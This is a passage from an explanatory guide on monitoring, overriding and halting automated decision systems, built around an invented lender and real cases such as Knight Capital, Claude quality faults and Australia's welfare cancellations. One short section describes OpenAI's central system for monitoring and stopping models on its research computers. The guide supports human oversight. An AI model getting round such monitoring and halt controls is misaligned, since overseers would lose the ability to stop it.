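The lender would face the same problem if its share of self-employed applicants doubled. A price-comparison site might be running a two-week promotion, people in the area might be leaving salaried jobs for good, or someone might have changed the online form to preselect "self-employed". The stability index would be identical in all three cases. The lender could wait out the promotion, might need a new threshold for the lasting change, and should correct the form immediately.

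Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams had more trouble telling technical faults from harmless changes than detecting that a metric had moved. As one participant put it, metrics "naturally go up or down". To tell the difference, teams often asked a business analyst who knew about a marketing campaign or a supply problem. Few teams recorded such events in a form the monitoring software could use.

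Data faults were the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions, and they often began in a part of the system that another team ran. When an alarm went off near the end of the pipeline and nobody was monitoring the earlier stages, staff had to trace the problem back by hand. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting for ingesting source data. Another discovered after a few months that one of its filters had been excluding a quarter of its data.

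The practitioners often had the information they needed, but not where they needed it. One team recorded every version of its settings but did not automatically match the date of a change with the sudden shift that followed it. The same team found that it got fewer false alarms by treating a shift as important only when several measures moved together, such as missing values in an input and the distribution of the model's predictions. For the lender, a rise in missing incomes that coincides with a jump in refusals deserves attention sooner than either one alone. However, a rule that requires two signals will miss a fault that produces only one.

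These are accounts of what people remember doing, since Leest and colleagues didn't examine the teams' dashboards or incident records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a later review of 44 studies, reaches a similar conclusion, but it partly relies on work by Leest and colleagues, so it is not fully independent support. According to the review, poorly calibrated monitors produce many alarms with little indication of what they mean in practice, and some teams respond by ignoring or disabling the monitors. Engineers need to know what changed, why, how serious it is, which component caused it and what to do next.

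Better thresholds would help, but setting them takes knowledge of the particular business. Practitioners in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found this especially hard for specialised uses, where they often had to monitor by hand or write their own scripts. Nirujan and colleagues also describe a method that uses a map of causes to trace drift to its likely source. This could save a lot of work, but someone has to draw the map and keep it up to date, and no focus group participant used such a map in production.

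### How faults in Claude escaped detection

Sometimes users notice a fault before any monitor does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, has published two detailed accounts of faults that its own tests missed. Claude is a general-purpose assistant that answers questions and writes code, rather than an automated decision system.

In August 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, dates the earliest to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other interfered with how the software selected the next word.

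On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the routing fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Some users were hit repeatedly, because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

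Users started complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It announced on 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. By 16 September it had finished rolling out the routing fixes on its own platforms and was still rolling them out on Amazon's.

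Anthropic says its evaluations were noisy and missed the faults users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports pointed to no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

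A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would be hard to find even with a good test. Suppose a company sends 1,000 test questions through its live service, and the model normally gets 900 right. About eight questions would go to the wrong servers. If the model failed all eight, the score would fall by less than one percentage point, which is within normal variation. Comparing results by server would reveal the fault much more clearly, because the extra wrong answers would all come from the same few machines. The invented lender can also compare decisions by software version, data supplier and application form, as long as each group is large enough.

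Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. The following spring, users of Claude Code again reported declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, blames three changes to the product:

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
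| Faulty attempt to clear old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Worse programming |

The company changed the reasoning time deliberately and told users about it, so that was a poor trade-off rather than a hidden fault. The forgetfulness is a more useful example for anyone who relies on tests, because it came from a programming error that passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The error affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

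Weeks of internal testing had also shown no sign of harm from the instruction to write shorter answers. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction in the 20 April release.

The causes differed from those of the previous summer, so the second episode doesn't prove that the promised improvements failed. But in both episodes, several changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, which made the combined effect look random. A single timeline showing every change alongside the complaints might have shortened both investigations. The lender could easily keep one that covers new versions, thresholds, forms and suppliers, as well as the marketing campaigns that Leest and colleagues' participants had to ask about.

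The lender can't rely on its customers to report faults as much as a maker of programming tools can. A programmer soon notices when a familiar tool starts losing information it used to retain, but most loan applicants see only one decision and can't tell whether the same application would have succeeded a month earlier.

### What every alarm needs

Before the lender switches an alarm on, it should name an owner who has to respond, and a deputy. It should set the deadline for responding according to how much harm could build up in the meantime. It should also choose a quick first check that lets the owner rule out the most likely cause, and decide what action follows if that check doesn't resolve the alarm.

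| Alarm | Owner | Deadline | First check | Linked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical income changes by more than half in a day | Lead engineer | One hour | Compare the supplier's raw records with yesterday's | Send affected applications to staff |
| Automatic approvals fall below 60% or rise above 80% in a day | Lead engineer | Four hours | Look for a new version, threshold or form on the timeline | Restore the previous version or setting |
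| Stability index for a week's scores passes 0.1 | Senior analyst | Three working days | Compare the bands by source of applicant | Send the head of lending a new forecast of defaults |
| Cumulative sum for missed first payments passes 1 point | Senior analyst | Two working days | Rule out a fault in collecting payments | Head of lending decides whether to lower the approval threshold |

The right actions depend on what the lender has prepared, such as an earlier version it can restore and enough staff to take over cases. The deadlines also have to match people's working hours. If the software approves loans at night while the lead engineer is asleep, a one-hour deadline only works if somebody else is on call or the system holds the affected applications until morning.

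If the owner of an alarm doesn't respond by the deadline, the alarm should go to the head of risk, who has the authority to stop the system. Otherwise a fault can keep running because the owner is ill or overworked.

The owner should also record what caused each alarm and what happened next. After six months, the analyst can see which alarms led to action and adjust the thresholds. An alarm that goes off every week without revealing a problem probably needs a higher threshold or a larger sample.

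An alarm that has never gone off is harder to judge, because the system may have been healthy all along or the alarm may be broken. The lender can check by entering monthly incomes in the annual-income field on a test copy of the system and seeing whether the lead engineer gets a message within the hour.

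## Giving people the means to overrule, restrict or stop the system

When an alarm reaches the lead engineer, somebody has to be able to change what the system does. A reviewer can overrule a single decision, for example by approving an applicant the software would refuse, or someone with stop authority can restrict, roll back or halt the whole system.

An organisation needs the means both to overrule individual decisions and to stop the system. If the invented lender's software starts misreading incomes, a reviewer can correct one application, but the software will repeat the mistake in the 9,000 cases a month that no reviewer sees. Halting the whole system to help one applicant with an unusual job would be excessive.

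### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Laws and policies mostly rely on people to overrule the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff must be free to use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around the first approach by having someone rubber-stamp the software's answers. The third is meant to prevent this, but none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely.

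Green then compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that most reviewers can't provide the intended protection. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. A reviewer may miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or may follow the software's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

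People also overrule good advice. According to Green's review, US judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increases the number of people in jail. Whether each extra detention is a mistake depends partly on how one weighs a defendant's liberty against the risk of a new crime. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, a disparity in the same review that is harder to defend.

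Green's article reviews studies of very different tools, so it gives no overall rate at which reviewers catch errors. For a more recent experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. The researchers also held interviews and workshops to learn how people had reached their decisions.

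Participants were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, according to a summary by the commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't remove it. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) instead emphasised that participants "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true if people seldom followed either system. Slowing reviewers down may help if they defer too much to the system, but it does little about their own prejudices.

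Either way, the reviewers didn't filter out biased advice. Someone who sees one case at a time may not be able to. If a lender's software refuses 30% of women and 20% of men with similar finances, each refusal can look reasonable on its own. The quality checker, who can compare hundreds of decisions, is much more likely to notice the difference.

### Why a high override rate isn't enough

The invented lender's reviewers override 15% of the software's suggestions, which might seem to show that they are thinking for themselves. But suppose that 100 of the 1,000 suggestions a month are wrong. The same 150 overrides can make the decisions better or worse:

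| | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewers A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Reviewers B | 60 | 90 | 130 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Reviewers B catch most of the software's mistakes, but at least half of their overrides are wrong.

The lender can't fill in this table from its records, because the labels for these cases arrive a year late or not at all. It can get part of the answer by planting test cases. If the analyst adds 40 invented applications with known faults, such as an income that doesn't match the bank statement, and reviewers catch 24 of them, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. At 15 minutes a case, this takes ten hours of reviewers' time. The analyst can also add faultless cases to measure how often reviewers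 object to them. Reviewers should know that the lender plants cases, and the software must not pay out money on them.

Green wants governments to require something similar. An agency would have to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works before it could use the algorithm, and the public could examine that evidence.

### Conditions that help reviewers

Human review has sometimes worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help staff decide which ones to investigate. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. The county gives supervisors full discretion over these decisions, but discretion alone can't explain the good result, because judges also have it and often use it badly.

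Review seems to work when reviewers know something the software doesn't, or can establish the right answer themselves. The investigators who re-examine US unemployment claims can find out what a claimant earned, and a loan reviewer can call an employer or ask about an odd payment. A reviewer who has only the form and the score the software produced from it has little to add. A case study of credit lending by the research institute HIIG concluded that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, which supports the lender's practice of sending middle-scoring applicants to staff.

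Reviewers also need enough time, and organisations tend to cut it when money is short. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an October 2026 speech in which Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that after cutbacks the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He would let AI tools run unattended only with minimal privileges, good risk management and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still wanted people involved.

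Rojas was mainly talking about network security, so his remarks don't show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about people. But the pressure he describes would affect the hypothetical lender too. Its two reviewers can spend 15 minutes on each of their 1,000 cases. If one leaves and isn't replaced, each case gets seven and a half minutes. The lender could still tell a regulator that a person decides every referred application, but that person might no longer have time to open the bank statements. It would be more honest to have the remaining reviewer check 500 cases properly and to decide openly what happens to the other 500.

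### Policies that don't say when to act

Restricting or stopping the whole system requires a trigger, meaning a defined condition for when someone should act. Lugo and Davis (2026) found in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that the policies for buying military software often lack one.

The paper traces two hypothetical programmes through the planning documents that the Department of Defense requires. One is an AI system that combines images, radar and intelligence reports to recommend targets. The other is a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each of five areas of concern, the paper assesses whether the department's policies give explicit, partial or no support.

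| Area | Support for the targeting system | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the team finds the supplementary guidance |
| Data | Partial | Rules on where training data came from and how well people labelled it |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after launch | Partial | Triggers for drift, retraining and renewed approval |
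| Human oversight | Partial | A point at which someone checks that people can override the system |

The policies call for monitoring after launch, and government-wide guidance covers rollback, but the policies set no baseline for recognising drift and no threshold for retraining. A team could watch the system's performance decline and still not know when it had to act. Lugo and Davis also warn that teams may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. The same policies were generally adequate for the flight planner, whose calculations don't depend on a learned model.

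This study examined documents about the planning phase, and one analyst made all the judgements. It doesn't show that any real programme failed to act. A capable team could write its own triggers, but it would have to know it needed them. Lugo and Davis recommend that planning documents state the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

### From closer sampling to a full stop

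The invented lender could put its own rules on a single page:

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample more closely | The first check after an alarm finds no cause | Senior analyst | One working day | Two weekly samples in a row look normal |
| Restrict case types | Forecast defaults reach 5%, or one type of case shows repeated errors | Head of lending, or head of risk if the deadline passes | Two working days | Someone has found the cause, and a sample of 200 restricted cases shows that the repair works |
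| Roll back | The trouble began with a new version or setting | Lead engineer, with standing permission from the head of risk | Four hours | The new version passes its old tests and a new one that reproduces the fault |
| Full stop | Harmful errors are continuing, and nobody can tell which cases they affect | Head of risk or deputy | One hour | The head of risk agrees in writing, and the system restarts on a tenth of its cases |

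*Closer sampling* means reading more decisions of the kind that caused concern. The analyst has time to read 200 automatic decisions a month, of which about 40 normally concern self-employed people. If the software gets 10% of that group's cases wrong, the analyst will find about four errors in a month, which may look like bad luck. If all 200 decisions came from that group, the analyst would find about 20 errors with the same amount of reading. But nobody would be reading the other groups' cases in the meantime, so the analyst shouldn't do this for long.

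*Restricting case types* limits which cases the software decides. The right restriction depends on the fault. If too many borrowers are defaulting, the lender can lower its approval threshold so that the 2,000 riskiest automatic approvals go to staff. If the software is wrongly refusing people, the lender can send staff the 2,000 automatic declines. In both cases, the software still makes 7,000 of its 9,000 decisions.

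However, moving cases to staff does little to account for rising rents if the staff work from the same forms as the software. The lender also has to change what it asks reviewers to check, for example by requiring proof of rent.

A restriction also needs a review date. Without one, nobody may be responsible for lifting it, and self-employed applicants could still be waiting several days longer than everyone else two years after the lender fixed the fault.

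*Rollback* removes only faults that arrived with the newer version. Restoring last year's model won't lower rents or correct a supplier's data. The engineer also needs to know exactly which data, model and settings made up the previous release. If release records are missing, as Lugo and Davis found, the engineer may restore a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback can also take time. OpenAI took about a day to return GPT-4o to its earlier version.

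The lender doesn't have to take these steps in order. If an income feed breaks, the head of risk should stop payments without first spending two weeks sampling. The steps are useful because most alarms are less clear, and a person who can only halt all lending or do nothing often won't act.

The conditions for restarting the system need as much care as the triggers for stopping it, because pressure to restart begins almost immediately. At the hypothetical lender, the head of risk has to agree to a restart because the head of lending has loan targets to meet. The system restarts on a tenth of cases, so a failed repair would affect about 33 applicants a day instead of 333.

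### Who decides the cases when the software stops?

A *fallback* is the way an organisation makes decisions while its system is restricted or stopped. For the invented lender, the obvious fallback is to have its reviewers decide the cases. Each case takes 15 minutes, and a reviewer has about 125 hours a month for casework after leave, training and meetings, so one reviewer can handle about 500 cases a month (125 × 4).

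| State of the system | Cases for staff each month | Hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 250 | 2 |
| Automation restricted to 7,000 cases | 3,000 | 750 | 6 |
| Full stop | 10,000 | 2,500 | 20 |

The lender has two reviewers. If the head of risk stops the system, they can decide only 1,000 of the month's 10,000 applications, and the other 9,000 applicants have to wait. To decide all 10,000, the reviewers could spend only 90 seconds on each. Without enough staff to take over, stopping the system therefore halts most lending, and a head of risk who knows this will be slow to do it.

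Keeping 18 spare reviewers on the payroll would be hard to justify for an event that may happen once in several years. Four extra reviewers would be enough for the restricted state, which is likely to be needed more often. The lender could train people in the collections and customer service departments to review loans and agree with their managers in advance when it can borrow them. An agency might supply others, but they would have to learn the lender's rules before the emergency.

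Even people already doing the job can lose their skills. Green notes that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. The lender's two reviewers see only middle-scoring applicants, so after a few years they may have little feel for the easy approvals and clear refusals that would make up most of their work if the system were stopped completely. Giving them a few dozen ordinary cases each month would keep them in practice, and the analyst could count those cases towards the quality checks.

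If the software stops only briefly, the lender may just need to queue applications. About 2,300 arrive in a week. Two reviewers would decide roughly 230 of them, perhaps starting with the people who need the money most urgently, and the repaired software could decide the rest once it restarted. This works if applicants can wait a week, the law allows the delay and the lender tells them about it, but not if the fault takes three months to repair.

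A simpler set of written rules can also serve as a fallback. The lender might automatically approve small loans for existing customers who have already repaid one, and send everyone else to staff. These rules will turn away or delay some good applicants, but staff can understand and check the rules. The lender has to write and test them in advance, because people invent bad rules in a crisis.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

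The US broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lacked most of these arrangements on 1 August 2012. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The failure began in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

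In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The switch started the new feature on seven servers, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped on its own.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

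After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

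Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because orders on those servers then started Power Peg as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

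The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight also had no automatic stop on the router, although the SEC noted that it already shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups automatically when they passed their limits.

A written rule alone might not have stopped Knight in time. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, it would have passed a $2 million limit in about a second. Even an alert employee with full authority would have needed a minute or two to read the screen and act. When harm builds up that quickly, the software has to stop itself, and people should decide when to restart it. The invented lender makes about ten automatic loans an hour, so a person has time to decide whether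 to stop the system.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after one of its trading desks kept using test data when real trading resumed. It fixed that fault but didn't ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. A lender that stops its system over a misread income field should likewise check whether it misreads other fields too before restarting.

### What a fast halt leaves unsettled

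Some organisations have since built very fast stops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company tries to contain and monitor its models from training to public release. One of the company's tools is a central system that tracks and can stop models running on its research computers. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system keeps working when other systems fail, and if it goes down, the models' output stops too.

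The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop. The time that matters to the people affected is longer:

total time = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

At Knight, the first warning came almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and staff spent most of the 45 minutes after the opening trying to understand the fault. A faster way to disconnect the system would have helped very little until someone decided to use it.

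The invented lender has the same problem on a longer timescale. If rents rise, the lender may take four months to notice the extra arrears and two days to choose a response. Cutting the time it takes to halt lending from an hour to 35 seconds would prevent about ten loans and, at the higher default rate, an average of 0.2 extra defaults. Noticing the arrears a month earlier would prevent 140 extra defaults. In Australia, officials took a long time to pause automated cancellations of welfare benefits, mostly for reasons other than the speed of the switch.

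After a fast halt, somebody also has to find and correct the bad decisions the system made before it stopped, and decide what happens to unfinished work. A research job can often wait until the next day, but a loan applicant may need the money for a rent deposit. Because research can often wait, OpenAI's choice to stop all output if the control system fails suits it. A hospital might instead keep its sepsis alerts running when the monitoring tool breaks, since the alerts may still be sound and patients would otherwise go without them.

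### Stopping too early and stopping too late

The lender can compare the two mistakes with a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a day's pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of pausing for a day. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose an alarm suggests that a supplier has started putting annual income in the field for monthly income. Applicants' incomes would appear twelve times higher than they are, and the software would approve the 67 people a day it normally declines. If 30% of them defaulted, the lender would make about 20 bad loans a day, costing it $40,000. Suppose instead that the lender holds all applications for a day. If a tenth of the 233 people it normally approves went elsewhere, and each would have earned it $300, it would lose about $7,000. The head of risk should therefore hold applications if the chance of a real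 fault is above 7,000 / 40,000, or about 17%.

The slower rise in defaults, from 4% to 6%, costs about $9,300 a day in extra bad loans, so the head of risk would need to be about 75% sure before ordering a one-day pause. Even then, the pause would achieve nothing, because rents will be just as high the next day. The lender should instead restrict its riskiest approvals and keep lending to other applicants.

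These sums include only the lender's money. They leave out the harm to borrowers who default and to the applicant who misses a rent payment during the pause. If a fault made the software refuse everyone, the lender would lose some business, but most of the harm would fall on people whose losses don't appear in its accounts. The outcome owner has to consider those losses separately.

The written rules should also list which actions stop and which continue, because an order to "stop the system" is too vague. A lender has reason to pause payments early, since it can release a held payment a day later but can't easily recover money that a borrower has spent. A welfare agency that pauses payments could leave people without food, but if it pauses cancellations, people keep their money while staff investigate.

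There is much more published evidence about late stops than about unnecessary ones. A late stop can lead to a large loss and a regulator's investigation, while outsiders rarely hear about an unnecessary stop that causes a short disruption and annoys some customers. The published cases therefore probably make hesitation look more common, compared with overreaction, than it really is. People can also intervene too much, as do the judges in Green's review who overrule recommendations to release defendants, though they were acting on single cases.

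Early, limited action should still be easy to take. At the hypothetical lender, the head of risk will sometimes pause payments and find nothing wrong. If the pause followed the written trigger, it was reasonable to lose $7,000 to avoid a possible $40,000 loss. If the finance director treats the pause as a blunder, the head of risk will wait longer next time, and each day of waiting on a real fault would cost more than five false alarms.

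## Keeping the system correct when laws, data or suppliers change

The invented lender's rules for restricting or stopping its system all depend on somebody noticing a fault, but some changes produce no visible sign of one. Suppose a new law required lenders to consider why an applicant had missed a past payment. The software would keep making the same decisions, with the same default rate, but some of its refusals would now be illegal.

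### Changes that can void an approval

An approval covers one version of a system, used for one purpose, with the data and laws of the time. Six kinds of change can take the system outside that approval. To illustrate all six, suppose the invented lender also has a supplier's language model read incomes from bank statements, following a written instruction called a *prompt*.

| Change | Who learns of it first | How the news reaches the head of lending |
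|---|---|---|
| Law or policy | Company lawyer | The lawyer sends the old and new wording, and the lead engineer lists the steps in the software that depend on it |
| Upstream data | Purchasing manager, if the supplier gives notice | The purchasing manager forwards the notice the same day |
| Supplier's model update | Possibly nobody at the lender | The lead engineer reruns 200 old bank statements each week and reports any change in the results |
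| Retraining | Data team | The data team can't release a model without the head of lending's signature |
| Threshold or prompt | Whoever edits it | The software holds the edit until a second person approves it, and notifies the head of lending |
| New use | A manager in another department | Anyone who wants access to the scores has to ask the head of lending |

The head of lending is responsible for the outcomes but is never the first to hear about a change in laws, data or suppliers. The person who hears first often can't tell how the change affects the system. A lawyer can see that the wording of a statute has changed but not know which code relies on it, and the engineer who knows the code probably doesn't read statutes. The lawyer therefore needs a written reply, even if the software doesn't have to change.

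A new use is easy to miss because nobody has changed the system. If the collections department starts using the loan score to decide which late payers to call, it is applying a model tested on new applicants to existing borrowers. Small additions also accumulate, as they did in Gorman's forecasting system, until nobody can explain the whole system.

### One word in an Australian welfare law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments, job interviews and other tasks they must do to receive welfare payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on the penalties, while contracted employment firms record most of the missed tasks.

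Someone enters a "penalty zone" if they collect five demerits in six months and Services Australia then judges them capable of meeting the requirements. Their first failure in the zone without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, their payment is cancelled, and they go four weeks without it and have to reapply.

Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if they rejected the person's excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when there was no reasonable excuse. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

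The computer system stayed as it was, so when an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse, it still cancelled the payment at once. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the officials didn't consider the new question either, so no one exercised the discretion. By 4 July 2024 the agencies had made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

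The system had become unlawful without any change to its code. In Alenezi's terms, the acceptance region had moved. Statistical drift tests wouldn't have detected this, because they compare a system with its own past, and a cancellation on 9 April 2022 would have looked just like one from the week before. A test that used past decisions as the right answers would even have given the software a better score for following the old law.

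### Why both agencies' checks missed it

DEWR's policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automated cancellations worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Both thought the amendment would bring the law into line with existing practice, so neither planned to change the practice.

Services Australia came close to catching the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on the draft was "critically important". After they met, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and later had no record of how it had reached that view. The amendment was a small part of a large bill that officials were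 preparing in a hurry.

Both agencies ran many checks after the law took effect. DEWR reviewed demerits and people's compliance histories, and before each software release it tested whether the code followed the department's business rules. But nobody had updated those rules for the new law, so software that broke the law could pass. Services Australia had a tool for finding decisions that the law didn't support, but the agency believed automatic cancellation was lawful. It also had a team that investigated serious harm to customers. The Ombudsman thought neither the tool nor the team was likely to have found the error, because a cancellation that followed the usual procedure showed no sign of poor administration.

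More checks of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. A better test would start from the Act. Someone who hasn't read the business rules could invent a case where a person misses a morning appointment and arrives that afternoon, then work out what the law requires. The official should be able to choose whether to cancel. The software didn't offer that choice, so it would have failed the test on the first run.

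### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Ombudsman doesn't reproduce the draft, but says once DEWR had it, the risk "assumed a high level of certainty". The department stopped these cancellations on 4 July and received the final advice in September.

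DEWR and the Ombudsman give different accounts of the delay. In DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), the Secretary said that it "became clear" in July 2024 that the decisions might be invalid, and that the department then stopped them immediately. The Ombudsman describes months of meetings and draft advice, including a gap of several months without real progress. He isn't sure that DEWR should have paused the decisions in September 2023, but he thinks it knew enough to do so by March 2024.

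That seems a fair place to draw the line. The 985 cancellations average about 36 a month, so if they were evenly spread, about 110 to 150 of them happened during the wait from March to July. Each cancellation took four weeks' income from someone probably already below the poverty line. At worst, a pause would have let some people keep money that an official could lawfully have stopped.

The Ombudsman reports that another 45 people wrongly had their payments cancelled automatically after the decision to pause. These cases fell under a different provision, for people who don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. DEWR paused that provision on 24 September 2024. The Ombudsman doesn't explain how the 45 cancellations happened, or whether they came before or after that date. An organisation that halts one kind of decision should count the harmful outcome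 every day afterwards, whichever rule or process caused it.

DEWR also made no announcement in July and didn't brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people of a cancellation that could no longer happen.

### Paying back the people affected

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's report, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. DEWR acknowledged that its checks were split between legal, policy and operational teams. In a separate review finished in June 2025, Deloitte couldn't give assurance that the computer system's decisions were sound.

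According to DEWR, another fault began in December 2020, and the department found it only in September 2024. The software for cancelling the payments of people who hadn't reconnected started the four-week period two days too early, which broke the rules. DEWR has also identified 8,546 people who may have been wrongly penalised since 8 April 2022 over how they lost a job.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that DEWR's approach to compensating the 964 people was neither fair nor reasonable. The department decided to pay only those who would have kept their benefits if an official had used the discretion properly. It had enough information in its own records to recommend payment for 603 people, but asked the other 361 for more information about events that were, in some cases, more than three years old.

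Only 54 of them replied, and DEWR recommended payment for 37. It added 11 more after rechecking its records. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each, and 313 people had no recommendation for payment. About two-thirds of those who replied succeeded, so some of those who did not reply probably had a good case too, though people with stronger cases may have been more likely to reply.

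The burden fell on people badly placed to carry it. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when or why the department had cancelled their payment. Anyone who had borrowed money to get by had to claim for that loss separately, and by December nobody had. The Ombudsman wanted the department to help people describe all their losses before it decided what to pay.

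In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) says the department will now invite affected people to claim. DEWR and Services Australia now have a protocol that sets out who does what when a law changes. Cancellations for persistent failures should return in early 2027, with a person involved in key parts of the decision.

Cancellations for failing to reconnect resumed on 26 October 2026. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in one year before the pause. The department had made resumption conditional on system testing, but *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that advocates don't think the government has shown how it fixed the problems. Publishing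 the test cases and their results would let outsiders check the department's work. The 2022 law also required DEWR to issue safeguards for digital services, but it still has only a draft.

### Log entry, retest or new approval

If every change had to go to the credit committee, which meets four times a year, the invented lender would leave known faults in place for months. If none did, the approval would soon describe a system that no longer existed. The lender can sort changes by asking three questions in order:

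1. Does the change affect the system's purpose, the people it covers or the law it has to follow? If so, it needs a new approval.
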